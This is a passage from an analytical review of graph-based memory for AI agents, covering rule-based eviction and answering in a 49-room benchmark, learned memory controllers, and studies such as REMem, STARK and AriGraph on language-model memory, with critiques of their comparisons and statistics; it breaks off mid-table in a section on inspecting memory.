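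The ranking at small capacities also changes with the details of the world. In the 2022 version, Kim and colleagues found that an agent with only episodic memory did best when capacity was small. They also found that two agents that held 16 memories each and pooled them answered more questions than one agent with 32, because together they saw more of the room.

The pre-filled agent started with general facts from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge. The simulator uses the same database to decide where objects usually go, so this agent began with perfect knowledge of those patterns. Its result of 116.5 is best read as an upper estimate of what general knowledge can contribute, because a care robot's general knowledge will be partly wrong for a new building.

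The two learning agents came to manage their memories differently. Both stored odd sightings, such as Frank's train at the circus, as episodes. When the agent that started with an empty memory saw Ann's bowl in its usual cupboard, it stored this as a general fact, whereas the agent with a pre-filled memory already had that fact stored and forgot the sighting. The agent that started with an empty memory also mistakenly stored the kitchen as the usual place for trains, although in this world their usual place is the zoo, which led to wrong answers.

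### Rules for answering and forgetting

In the 49-room version, revised in February 2026, Kim and colleagues replaced the separate episodic and semantic graphs with a single long-term graph. At each step the agent answers a question such as (Sarah, at_location, ?) and then moves to a neighbouring room or stays put. An episode has 100 steps, so the maximum score is 100.

The qualifiers on each triple, *time_added*, *last_accessed* and *num_recalled*, each support one rule for choosing an answer and one for eviction.

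| Qualifier | To answer, the agent picks the fact it has | To make room, the agent deletes the fact it has |
|---|---|---|
| time_added | most recently added (MRA) | held longest, or first in, first out (FIFO) |
| last_accessed | most recently used (MRU) | least recently used (LRU) |
| num_recalled | most frequently used (MFU) | least frequently used (LFU) |

*A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026), a later account of the same experiments written for a journal, explains how the qualifiers change. When the agent stores a new fact, it sets time_added and last_accessed to the current step and num_recalled to zero. If it sees the same thing again, it stores a second copy with fresh qualifiers. Two facts that place Sarah in different rooms can both stay in the graph, and the agent chooses between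 them only when it is asked a question.

If the object is in the room with the agent, the agent answers from what it sees and doesn't change any qualifiers. Otherwise it answers from memory and updates the fact it used, setting last_accessed to the current step and adding one to num_recalled. These updates can change both the agent's next answer and which fact it deletes next.

### Where is Sarah?

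Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, give a small example in which the rules disagree. It is step 12, and the agent has room for three facts:

| Fact | time_added | last_accessed | num_recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah is in the living room | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Sarah is in the kitchen | 10 | 10 | 1 |
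| The floor lamp is in the attic | 2 | 9 | 3 |

When asked where Sarah is, an agent using MRA (most recently added) answers "kitchen", because that memory was added at time 10 and the "living room" memory at time 4. An agent using MRU (most recently used) answers "living room", because that memory was last used at time 11 and the "kitchen" memory at time 10. An agent using MFU (most frequently used) also answers "living room", because that memory has been used five times and the "kitchen" memory once. If Sarah has recently moved to the kitchen, only MRA gives the right answer.

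When a new observation arrives, the agent has to delete something. Under FIFO it deletes the lamp, which it added first, at step 2. Under LRU it also deletes the lamp, which it accessed least recently, at step 9. Under LFU it deletes the fact that Sarah is in the kitchen, because it has recalled that fact only once, even though this was its only up-to-date fact about her. After the LFU deletion, all three answering rules give the living room, and the graph contains one frequently used location for Sarah and no sign that there was ever a newer one.

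FIFO and LRU also lose useful information here. The floor lamp is one of the objects that never move, so its location would have stayed true for the rest of the episode.

Recall counts can also reinforce themselves. A new fact starts with a count of zero, so an agent using MFU will choose an older fact about Sarah that it has already used to answer a question. Each use raises the older fact's count further. An agent that uses MFU throughout will keep giving Sarah's old location until it evicts that fact or meets her in person, and LFU eviction tends to keep facts with high counts.

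Even so, LFU eviction did surprisingly well. At each of ten memory capacities, Kim and colleagues tried every combination of rules and selected the one with the best training score. Eight of the ten selected combinations used LFU. This is probably because the agent never recalls most of its facts. Those facts all tie at zero recalls, and the agent breaks ties by deleting the fact it accessed least recently. LFU therefore works much like LRU for most of the memory, but spares the few facts that have already proved useful.

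### Finding a way through the rooms

The agent also uses its memory to decide where to go. It builds a map from the stored links between rooms and uses breadth-first search to find a route to the room it has visited least. This search checks every room one move away, then every room two moves away, and so on. The agent then takes the first step of the route.

The inner walls open and close, so an agent can remember conflicting facts about the same side of a room. At step 0 the library has a wall to the north, but at step 99 that side opens onto the foyer. An agent that has seen both uses MRA, MRU or MFU to decide which to believe, just as it does for Sarah. It also updates the qualifiers of each link it relies on, so a high recall count may mean only that the agent often planned a route through that link.

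There are three rules each for answering, exploring and evicting, which makes 27 combinations. None of the rules needs training. Anyone with a copy of the memory can work out what the agent will do next, except when it chooses randomly between tied facts.

### How the graph agents scored

Kim and colleagues compared these agents with an LSTM (a recurrent neural network built to carry information over long sequences) and a Transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models). Both networks received the same triples as a list of vectors and dropped the oldest when the list was full.

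Kim and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, with room for 512 facts, the best graph agent answered 46.52 of the 100 test questions correctly, while the best network answered 11.2. At capacities from 0 to 16 facts, however, the networks did better.

The networks lead because they can answer without a stored sighting of the object. A graph agent with no long-term memory can answer only when the object is in the same room, which is true for at most 2 of the 100 questions. A network keeps its weights from one training episode to the next, so it can learn which answers tend to earn points. Kim and colleagues call this "reward-driven guessing", though some of it may be real knowledge, since half the objects stand in the same rooms in every episode. Either way, nobody can trace such an answer to an observation.

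The journal version revises the main figures. The 46.52 was the highest test score among the 27 combinations of rules, so picking that combination required seeing the test results first. The combination with the best training score gets 45.64. The best neural score, now taken over more networks and every capacity, rises to 14.2, so the ratio of the rule-based score to the neural score falls from about four to a little over three. In the cover letter, Kim and colleagues thank the reviewers for finding "real errors" and say they rechecked every comparison.

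| Agent | Test score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Can see the true state of the whole world | 100 |
| Graph with qualifiers, capacity 512 | 45.64 |
| Graph without qualifiers, capacity 512 | 42.08 |
| Best neural network, any capacity | 14.20 |
| Graph agent with no long-term memory | 2 at most |

Without long-term memory, the graph agents can answer almost nothing. The dates and counts stored as qualifiers matter much less at this capacity, since an agent that stores triples without them loses fewer than 4 points. Most of the gap between the graph agents and the networks must therefore come from something else.

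The choice among the 27 combinations also matters little when memory is plentiful:

| Capacity | Worst combination | Median | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.80 | 9.68 | 15.52 |
| 128 | 23.80 | 30.56 | 33.20 |
| 512 | 45.28 | 45.72 | 46.52 |

An episode produces only about 500 to 600 observations, so an agent that can store 512 of them rarely has to delete any. Doubling the capacity to 1,024 changes each combination's score by at most 0.16 points. The answering rules probably rarely give different answers, because objects that stay put never produce conflicting locations, and at the end of one episode the agent's memory had locations for only 6 of the 18 objects that move.

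Kim and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call the gap between 46 and 100 the "irreducible cost" of seeing one room at a time. Every moving object follows a fixed list of preferred directions, and every inner wall follows a fixed schedule. An agent that worked out these patterns could predict where an object had gone since it was last seen, whereas the graph agents only look up the last sighting.

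### How fair is the comparison?

The graph agents and the networks face different tasks. A network has to choose an answer and a move together, which gives 245 options with 49 rooms and 5 moves. It learns from 200 episodes in which only correct answers earn points, so it gets no direct credit for finding a new room. The graph agent has a ready-made search procedure and rules for looking up answers. The networks are also tiny by current standards, with fewer than 70,000 adjustable numbers each.

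These differences affect what the agents see. At capacity 512, the LSTM stops finding new rooms around step 30 and the Transformer around step 50. The graph agents visit all 49 rooms, by step 70 with qualifiers and step 74 without. An agent that never enters the mudroom can't store the fact that the sofa is there, however good its memory. The scores therefore depend on both how well an agent remembers and how well it explores, and the experiment can't separate the two.

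An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence made this point about the earlier submission and called the comparison "substantially confounded". The reviewer also noted that the networks had no explicit record of time to match the graph's qualifiers, and warned against treating the number of rooms visited as evidence of good memory.

In response, Kim and colleagues trained more networks that also receive the time each observation arrived. Averaged over capacities, this raised training scores by about one point and slightly lowered test scores, but every difference was within the normal variation between runs. The lack of dates therefore probably doesn't explain the networks' low scores. The new runs don't address the other half of the objection, which is that the networks still have to learn to explore while the graph agents have a built-in search procedure.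 A useful control would have the same procedure handle exploration for a network that only has to answer questions. Kim and colleagues deliberately left this out because they consider coping without built-in search part of what they want to measure.

That is a reasonable aim for a benchmark, but it limits the conclusion. The experiment shows that a graph with suitable hand-written procedures beats a small network that has to learn everything from a few thousand rewards, but not that storing the past as a graph is better than storing it as vectors when everything else is equal.

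The world also suits the method unusually well. The simulator's graph of the true state uses the same names and relations as the agent's memory, so the agent never has to work out whether two names mean the same person. No observation is wrong. Every question asks for the current location of one object, so the agent can answer with a single lookup. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has no questions that compare times or combine several facts.

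The test is also easier than the word "test" suggests, because it uses the same rooms, walls, objects, movements and questions as training and changes only the order of the questions. This is a fair way to check whether a network has memorised a sequence of answers, and the networks do score about a fifth to a quarter lower than in training. The graph agents' scores don't drop, but there was little reason to expect a drop, since these agents learn nothing in training and start each episode with an empty memory. Nobody has yet reported how any of these agents performs in an unfamiliar building.

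Kim and colleagues also exclude agents built on large language models, because the effect of memory would be hard to separate from the effects of the model's earlier training and its prompt. The omission matters in practice because a full episode of 500 to 600 short facts would fit easily into the context window of a current model, which might then not need a graph.

### Learning what to keep when memory is scarce

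The fixed rules differ most when the agent has too little space, so learning could help most there. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026), in *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability*, gave the 49-room agent a capacity of 128, about a quarter of what it sees in an episode. The agent answers, explores and evicts by fixed rules, and learns only whether to keep or drop each new fact.

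The researchers use one small network to score each new fact separately, with one value for keeping it and another for dropping it. This accommodates the number of new facts changing from step to step, which is awkward for a network with a fixed set of outputs. It also avoids choosing for all the facts at once, which would mean 2ⁿ possible choices for n facts, or 64 for six. The reward comes only from correct answers, so a decision to keep Sarah's location can be rewarded only through later questions.

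| How the agent decides what to keep, capacity 128 | Test score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 38.92 | 3.09 |
| Keep only facts not already in memory | 31.96 | 1.26 |
| Keep everything | 29.68 | 2.32 |
| Keep each fact with a 50% chance | 22.44 | 3.57 |

The learned choice beats the best fixed one by about 7 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference over five runs. It also beats the best of the 27 rule combinations, which scored 33.20 at this capacity. This is the strongest evidence in the Room experiments that learning to manage a graph memory helps.

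The researchers then examined which facts one trained agent kept over a test episode. It kept 224 and dropped 336. It kept its own location 98 times out of 100, which it needs in order to know where it has been. It also kept 58 of 60 sightings of objects that appear in the questions. It dropped 332 of the 400 links between rooms, perhaps because moving walls make them unreliable.

Part of this skill may be specific to the one building. The network has a separate vector for each named room and object, and its test reused the training questions in a different order. It could therefore have learned which names are worth remembering without learning what makes a fact useful in general. In a new building, it would have to learn the names again.

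A network that also took the agent's long-term memory as input scored slightly lower, at 35.08. More elaborate networks that used the type of each relation, or both the type and the qualifiers, scored only about 14. The researchers didn't tune each design separately, so these low scores may come from too little training and aren't necessarily a reason to ignore qualifiers.

### Learning which rule to apply

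In the Sarah example, the agent would do best answering with MRA and evicting with LRU or FIFO, but another situation might call for a different combination. The controller that Kim and colleagues presented in July 2026 learns to choose one at every step.

A graph neural network first encodes the memory by computing a vector for each node that combines information from its neighbours. Three further parts of the network then score the rules, one for answering, one for exploring and one for eviction. The agent applies the highest-scoring rule in each category, using the same fixed procedures as before. If MRA scores highest, the agent reports the location it added most recently, and the network can't change that answer.

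The answering part learns only from the immediate reward, because an answer is right or wrong at once. The exploring and forgetting parts learn from discounted future rewards, as the 2023 agent did, because moving to a new room or deleting a fact may matter many steps later.

A person can see which rule the controller chose at each step, but what led the network to choose it is hidden in its latent state. In the test run the researchers plotted, the controller mostly chose MRU early in the episode and shifted towards MRA later. The researchers suggest that recently used facts are likely to still be relevant at first, and that the newest observations matter more as the episode goes on.

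They tested the controller only at capacity 512. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| How the agent chooses its rules | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules throughout (MRU, MRU, LRU) | 44.48 (1.23) | 45.64 (1.21) |
| At random | 43.36 (0.83) | 46.28 (1.46) |
| Learned, network reads links only | 46.92 (0.41) | 46.04 (1.44) |
| Learned, network also reads relation types | 47.08 (0.30) | 47.00 (1.67) |
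| Learned, network also reads qualifiers | 46.72 (0.89) | 47.28 (0.98) |

The best controller scores 47.28 on the test and choosing rules at random scores 46.28, a difference of one correct answer per 100 questions. With five runs each and standard deviations of about 1 and 1.5, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to +2.9, so the true difference could easily be zero. The best controller is also the highest-scoring of five learned versions, two of which, including the one that reads only links, scored below random choice.

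The same controller does better in training, where it scores 3.4 points higher than random choice, far more than variation between runs would explain. It seems to learn something useful about the questions in their training order, but most of the benefit disappears when the order changes.

Kim and colleagues conclude that learned selection improves performance on the test, but a one-point gap is too small to support that. A safer conclusion is that a network can choose the agent's rules without a noticeable loss of accuracy, and that people can still see which rule the agent applied.

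A larger gain was unlikely at a capacity of 512. The best and worst fixed combinations are only about 1.2 points apart there, so a controller can gain little by switching between them. At 128 they are more than 9 points apart, so a test at that capacity would give a much better idea of whether learning to choose the rules is worthwhile.

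## Do language-model agents reason better about their past with a graph?

In the 49-room world, one lookup is enough to answer any question, and every fact was correct when the agent stored it. A language-model assistant may have to answer from months of conversation, and some questions depend on many events. Researchers therefore distinguish two abilities. Recollection is reporting a particular event, including when and where it happened and who was there, as in "When did Melanie paint a sunrise?" Reasoning across events is working out an order, a count or a length of time from several memories, as in "How many times has Melanie gone to the beach in 2023?" Both questions come from LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,986 questions about ten long synthetic conversations.

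To answer the beach question, the agent has to find every trip from the right year and count each one once, even if Melanie mentioned it in two conversations. A graph of dated facts should help, since a program can select facts by person, relation and year. But graph memories do no better at recollection than a model that reads the whole conversation, and some do much worse than plain search. The best of them has a large advantage on questions about the order of events, but much of that advantage seems to come from the tools that search the graph.

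### How REMem stores and searches the past

*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) introduced that system. Suppose Alice writes on 20 January 2024 that she fixed the fence last Monday and bought three cows from Peter on the 15th. A language model first turns the message into gists, one-sentence summaries of single events. Each gist starts with the time of the message, and the model adds a calendar date after any relative date, so "last Monday" becomes "last Monday (15 January 2024)".

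The model then extracts triples such as (Alice, purchased, 3 cows). Qualifiers record the time of the message and the time of the event, much as Zep does. A second triple, (cow purchase, source, Peter), treats the purchase itself as an entity, which preserves Peter's part in it. If a later message contradicts an earlier one, REMem keeps both.

REMem puts all of this into one graph. It links the subject of each triple to its object, any two gists whose embeddings are very similar, and each gist to every phrase extracted from the same stretch of conversation. A link between a gist and "Peter" may therefore mean only that Peter came up in the same session. An average LoCoMo conversation produces about 730 gists and 25,000 of these gist-to-phrase links.

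Shu and colleagues tested two ways of using the graph. The one-step version runs a single embedding search and answers from the results. In the multi-step version, the model can call several tools in turn:

- search by meaning, using embeddings
- search by keyword
- fetch the surroundings of a particular gist
- list the facts about an entity, with options to filter by date, sort or count
- give the final answer

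The model chooses each call after seeing the results of the last one. It can take up to three steps for questions about recollection and up to five for questions that require reasoning across events.

### One question through the tools

The prompt for the multi-step version includes a worked example in the style of Test of Time, a benchmark that replaces names and relations with codes. The question in the example is who held role R11 at E57 immediately after E95. R11 could be "manager", for instance, and E57 a care home.

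1. The model runs a keyword search for "E95 was the R11 of E57". The results include the triple (E95, was the R11 of, E57), which runs from 15 January 2020 to 20 March 2022.
2. The model asks for facts about E57 with the same relation, starting from the date on which E95 left. The results include (E0, was the R11 of, E57), from 21 March 2022 to 15 June 2023.
3. The model sees that E0's term began the day after E95's ended, and answers E0.

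A single similarity search is unreliable here because every past manager of the care home matches the question about equally well. Only the dates show who came next, and the date to look for depends on the result of the first search.

The date filter can also cause errors. When asked where Barack Obama studied after his elementary school in Menteng, REMem listed the universities he attended later and missed Punahou School, which came next. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model's filters don't always match what "after" means in the question, for instance in whether they include the boundary date.

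### Results against the alternatives

Besides LoCoMo and Test of Time, the researchers used REALTALK, which contains real conversations, and Complex-TR, which has questions about the careers and education of real people. LoCoMo and REALTALK mainly test recollection, while Complex-TR and Test of Time test reasoning across events. On Test of Time, an answer had to match the reference answer exactly. On the other three benchmarks, a language model judged whether each answer was correct.

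| Method | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in context | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Embedding search, NV-Embed-v2 | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Embedding search, Qwen3 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 80.9 | 70.3 |
| Keyword search | – | – | – | 80.8 |
| Mem0 | 49.7 | 14.3 | 41.0 | – |
| Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 | 78.8 | – |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
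| REMem, one step | 77.5 | 65.3 | 82.6 | 72.5 |
| REMem, multi-step | 76.2 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

REMem and the full text score about the same on the two conversation benchmarks. On LoCoMo, REMem scores 77.5, with a 95% interval of 75.9 to 79.4 that includes the full text's 76.7. REMem's small lead also depends on 446 questions that the agent should decline because the conversations don't answer them. The one-step version gets 65.3% of these right, compared with 55.0% for the full text. On the other 1,540 questions, the full text scores about 83% and REMem about 81%, based on the category scores.

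On conversations, REMem helps mainly by giving the model much less to read. The model reads about 26,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per LoCoMo question when given the full text, about 9,000 with REMem's multi-step version, and about 900 with its one-step version. Building the graph takes extra computation, but only once per conversation.

Two of the structured memories, Graphiti (the open-source counterpart of Zep) and Mem0, do far worse than embedding search. Shu and colleagues think Graphiti's focus on entities loses the context that connects the parts of an event. Graphiti's runs also ended in a refusal for 954 LoCoMo questions, only 39% of which were unanswerable. Mem0 extracted many statements but discarded most of them. HippoRAG 2, which links concepts to the original passages and does not treat time specially, performs about as well as embedding search, probably because it still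 retrieves those passages.

The researchers produced the Graphiti and Mem0 scores by running the open-source versions themselves, and other studies report very different numbers. *RippleMem* (2026) reports 76.7 for Zep and 66.0 for Mem0's graph version on LoCoMo. Different models, settings or questions could explain the gap. The researchers' scores are therefore better evidence that a graph memory can score below plain search than of how much worse a particular product is.

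### Which questions about time get easier?

REMem's lead is large on Test of Time, at 93.1 against 79.7 for the full text, but it varies a lot between types of question:

| Type of question | Full text | Keyword search | REMem, one step | REMem, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came before or after | 72.0 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 97.4 |
| What came first or last | 81.1 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| What held at a given time | 86.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 99.4 |
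| What held during another event | 83.7 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Putting events in a timeline | 46.3 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 92.9 |
| When something happened | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How long something lasted | 93.4 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| How many events in a period | 76.3 | 65.1 | 52.0 | 71.4 |

The gains are mostly on questions about order and overlap. Duration was already easy. REMem does worse than the full text on counting, probably because a count is wrong if even one event is missing, and each search returns only the ten best matches. Counting was also REMem's weakest type of time question on LoCoMo, with 60% correct, though there were only 35 such questions.

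The one-step version uses the same graph as the multi-step version but scores 20.6 points lower on Test of Time, below a plain keyword search. A graph of dated facts is therefore not enough unless the model can also search several times and filter by date. None of the baselines let the model do this with plain text, so we can't tell how much of the 93.1 depends on having a graph.

Better prompting can close much of the gap too, at least on Complex-TR. TISER, a prompt that guides the model through temporal reasoning, raises embedding search's score from 80.4 to 88.3, close to REMem's 89.6. The same prompt raises REMem's score to 92.0. On Test of Time, however, TISER doesn't help embedding search, perhaps because the search results often lack the necessary facts.

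Most of these runs used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. With the stronger GPT-5-chat, the score on Test of Time rises to 84.5 when the model is given the full text and to 99.0 when it uses REMem. This suggests the tools still help a better model, though GPT-5-chat is now more than a year old.

### What does the structure itself add?

Shu and colleagues removed parts of the multi-step system one at a time while keeping the same model:

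| Version | LoCoMo | Complex-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.2 | 89.6 |
| Without gists | 48.9 | 80.9 |
| Without triples | 74.1 | 87.2 |
| Without links between similar gists | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| Without search by meaning | 72.8 | 88.1 |
| Without search by keyword | 76.8 | 87.5 |

REMem's dated sentences, or gists, matter much more than its triples. Without the gists, its score on LoCoMo falls to about the level of Graphiti and Mem0. Removing the triples lowers its score by only about two points on each benchmark, but by 7 points on LoCoMo questions that require combining several pieces of information. Triples seem useful as an index for finding related events, but a poor substitute for a description of what happened.

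*RippleMem* gives better evidence that links can help. Its researchers kept the model, the extracted memories and the answering method the same, and changed only how the agent retrieves memories. Normally the agent searches for relevant memories and then follows links to others. When it doesn't follow links, accuracy on LoCoMo falls from 87.1 to 83.1. If this change also gave the model less to read, the loss of links explains only part of the drop.

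*Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) reports the opposite result. It compares a graph with an ordinary vector store built from the same conversations, using the same model to answer. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, the model answered 53.6% correctly with the vector store and 45.4% with the graph. It did better with the graph only on questions about time, scoring 29.3% against 27.8%, a difference of two questions out of 133. Rusu and colleagues used a single small model for extraction, and they caution that their result applies to this kind of pipeline and not to graph memory in general.

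In that experiment, the two systems also gave the model different things to read. The vector store returned the original messages, while the graph returned nodes and links that a model had extracted from them. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a system searches and what it passes to the model. According to the paper, Zep and Mem0's graph version pass on extracted facts or summaries, whereas the standard LongMemEval method searches extracted facts but passes on whole sessions. Comparisons between a graph and a flat store therefore often compare short facts with full text as well.

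Hu and colleagues also show that ordinary implementation choices affect retrieval. On the larger version of LongMemEval, they varied how a flat index, with no graph, stored summaries, facts and keywords alongside the raw text. The share of relevant sessions among the top five results ranged from 71% to 77%. That six-point range is larger than the effect of the links in *RippleMem*, although the two studies measure different things.

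*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a similar comparison from document search. GraphRAG, a system for answering broad questions about a collection of documents, groups related entities and has a language model write a report on each group. Judges found its answers more comprehensive and diverse than those from vector search. But summaries written without a graph also improved the answers in these ways, and one of the analyses found no significant difference between the two methods. Most of the benefit in this comparison probably came from summarising.

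### Questions that need a complete list

The case for structure is much stronger when answering a question requires finding *all* the matching facts or establishing that there are none. Suppose the nurse asks which days last month Rosa had no recorded dose. A search for the ten most similar memories will return days when she took her pills, but retrieving more of these can't show that another day has no record. A query over typed facts can list every recorded dose and compare the list with the calendar.

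*Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (Adam, 2026) tested a memory for software projects that stores decisions, constraints and lessons as typed records, with links to show which decision replaced which. On a public collection of 835 records, the system scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on questions about complete sets, absences and replaced decisions. Mem0 scored between 0.06 and 0.27, although its store contained the relevant facts.

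Adam also flattened the graph's content into text and searched it by keyword. The overlap with the correct set, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for the graph and 0.34 for the text. Both held the same content, so missing information can't explain the difference, but the retrieval method changed along with the structure. Adam's company sells the engine behind the system, and some of the reference answers came from queries over structured data, which may favour the graph. Even so, we should expect a large gap when one system can list every match and the other returns a short ranked selection.

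The two systems were about equal at simply finding relevant records. The graph covered 82% of the expected material, and Mem0 covered between 67% and 90%. Adam predicted that the graph's advantage would grow with the size of the store, but it stayed roughly constant between 50 and 634 records.

These results support typed fields and exact queries, which don't require a graph. A table with columns for person, medicine, time, place and source could also answer the nurse's question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, notes that a relational database can hold such records with stable identities and explicit times. It recommends adding a vector store or graph only after measuring a retrieval failure that the addition would fix. A graph is more useful when users repeatedly ask questions that follow several links, such as which residents take a medicine that interacts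 with something a particular doctor prescribed.

*Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that following links also has a risk, since one wrong link can cause errors in several lines of reasoning. If the graph has merged two residents called Rosa, every route through that node may mix up their medicines, whereas one wrong sentence in a log affects only the answers that use it.

### Long context and growing histories

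If the whole history fits in the model's context window, the simplest option is to let the model read all of it. *STARK* (Jain, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory systems with Claude models that received the full text. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.34 out of 5 with the full text, while Mem0, Zep and two other memory systems scored between 2.50 and 2.70. Only the paper's own system, which uses two linked graphs, scored higher, at 3.56.

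On LongMemEval the ranking reversed. The same Claude model scored 1.77 on extracting information, compared with 2.00 for Zep and 4.38 for STARK. Jain and colleagues explain that the histories no longer fit in the model's context window. The low score therefore mainly reflects missing text, and a model with a large enough window might do much better.

The length of the history can also change which memory system is best. *Ground Truth First*, a July 2026 study, followed six fictional users for nine weeks and asked questions at three points. One system, the curated map, keeps a summary of limited size and has a language model decide what stays in it. Another, the layered system, combines a graph with such a summary.

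| Length of history | Vector search | Curated map | Graph | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 75.3 | 81.2 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| Six weeks | 68.8 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 85.8 |
| Nine weeks | 74.7 | 78.4 | 90.4 | 93.2 |

The map would lead the graph by 5 points in a three-week test but trail it by 12 in a nine-week test. The study attributes this reversal to eviction. On questions about the earliest material, the map fell from 96% to 72% as it ran out of space, while the graph rose from 94% to 100%. Eviction explains the map's losses well, but the map's overall score fell by less than 3 points. Most of the reversal comes from the graph's overall rise of more than 14 points, which better recall of old material can only partly explain.

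The comparison also included only six users. The shift towards the graph appeared in five of them with the original judge and in all six with a judge from another model family (p = 0.063 and p = 0.031). The layered system scored highest overall, but its author designed it after seeing an earlier version fail on the short-history questions, and has released it as a software library.

Reading the full transcript remained competitive even at nine weeks. The layered system scored higher than the full transcript with one judge and lower with the other, while reading about half as much text per question. That saving should grow, because the transcript gets longer every week while the amount the layered system retrieves grows much more slowly. For a care robot that runs for years, the smaller amount of reading is a better reason to have a separate memory than any difference in accuracy so far.

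Very long histories are hard for every kind of memory. Roynard cites results from BEAM, a benchmark with histories of up to ten million tokens. At that length, all the systems tested scored about 0.12 out of 1 on reasoning about time and below 0.05 on resolving contradictions. *Ground Truth First* and BEAM together suggest that scores on LoCoMo, where a whole conversation is about 26,000 tokens, are a poor guide to how well memory works after years of use.

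### AriGraph and agents that act

All these benchmarks test question answering. An earlier system, *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, July 2024; published at IJCAI 2025), used a graph to help an agent act. The agent, Ariadne, plays text games in which it has to explore rooms, find keys or follow a recipe.

At each step, a language model extracts triples such as (grill, is in, garden) from the game's description of the scene. These triples form the semantic part of the memory, and the agent deletes one when a new observation shows that it is out of date. The complete description becomes an episodic node linked to all the triples that came from it. The agent can therefore find a recipe through a triple about one of its ingredients and then read the recipe in full.

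To decide which past scenes to retrieve, the agent first finds relevant triples and then scores each scene:

`relevance = (n / N) × log₂ N`

N is the number of triples from the scene, and n is how many the search found. If the search finds four of a kitchen's eight triples, the kitchen scores 4/8 × 3 = 1.5. A corridor with two triples, both found, scores 1. The logarithm favours scenes with more detail, and a scene with only one triple scores zero because its text probably adds little to the triple.

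Anokhin and colleagues compared this memory with a full history, a running summary, vector search and two more elaborate text memories. All the agents used GPT-4 and the same planning and decision-making modules. In a treasure hunt with 12 rooms, only Ariadne found the treasure, in about fifty steps. It also finished a version with 36 rooms and seven keys. Keeping the complete descriptions helped most in the cooking game, where the agent needed the exact recipe, and less in a cleaning game, where old descriptions gave outdated locations for objects.

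The graph also gave Ariadne two abilities that the other agents lacked. A "go to location" command worked out a route from the stored links between rooms, and a hand-written procedure listed the exits Ariadne hadn't tried. As in the 49-room world, this makes it hard to separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of a built-in way to explore. Each score also averages only the best three of five attempts, which hides unreliable performance.

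In the dungeon game NetHack, Ariadne saw only its current room or corridor and scored 593 on average. An existing agent scored 342 with the same view and 675 when it could see everything explored so far on the level. The graph seems to have made up for much of the missing information, but each average comes from only three runs, and Ariadne's scores had a standard deviation of 203.

Later systems have kept AriGraph's basic idea. REMem also links readable text to the triples extracted from it, and its ablations support keeping the text. Liu and colleagues place AriGraph in the same family as A-MEM and Mem0's graph version, in which a language model creates the links between memories. Much of the testing has since moved from games to conversations, so there is less recent evidence on whether a graph helps an agent choose actions. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current models at using a long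 history, so the graph's advantage over reading the full history may have shrunk since 2024.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The nurse may want to know whether the robot reminded Rosa at eight o'clock, what it told her, and what it did when she refused. Nearly all the questions in these benchmarks are about what users said or what happened to other people. The closest to the nurse's are 56 questions in LongMemEval about something the assistant itself said earlier. Rusu and colleagues' graph fell furthest behind the vector store on these questions, with 61% correct against the vector store's 91%. Rusu and colleagues think splitting a message into entities loses the original wording. A nurse checking what the robot told Rosa about her dose would need that wording.

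Good answers about the past also don't guarantee good decisions. *Ground Truth First* reports that agents with near-perfect results on LoCoMo did badly on the MemoryArena benchmark, where they had to use their memories to make a series of decisions. Jain and colleagues measured results at work in an eight-week trial with 40 managers who used an assistant for negotiating with suppliers. With STARK, managers needed 18% fewer rounds of negotiation per deal. This is encouraging evidence that memory can be useful, but the trial measured what managers achieved with advice and didn't test whether the assistant can report its own past actions correctly.

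LoCoMo's answer key also contains mistakes. An audit by Penfield Labs, cited in *Ground Truth First*, found errors that affected the score in 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%). A language-model judge also accepted 63% of the answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. Shu and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with a human on 93 of 100 answers. Still, with this many errors in the key, a difference of one or two points on LoCoMo means very little.

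Complex-TR asks about real people, so a model may know the answers from its training and not need memory. Test of Time avoids this by replacing names with codes, but its statements are already short, formal and dated, which removes most of the difficulty of building a graph. REMem did best on this benchmark, the one where extraction is easiest. REMem also builds its graph in one batch before the questions begin, while a working agent has to keep adding to its memory as it acts. Shu and colleagues describe this continual updating as an unsolved engineering problem.

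## What can a person find out by inspecting the memory?

Someone with access to the graph can search it directly, which is most useful when the agent's answers are in doubt. In the benchmarks so far, a language model searched the memory and a person saw only the model's answer.

### Queries for an inspector

Suppose the graph of Nicole's assistant holds three reports about her laptop:

| Fact | True from | True until | Added | Source |
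|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop in kitchen | Tue 10:15 | Thu 00:00 | Tue 10:15 | Nicole |
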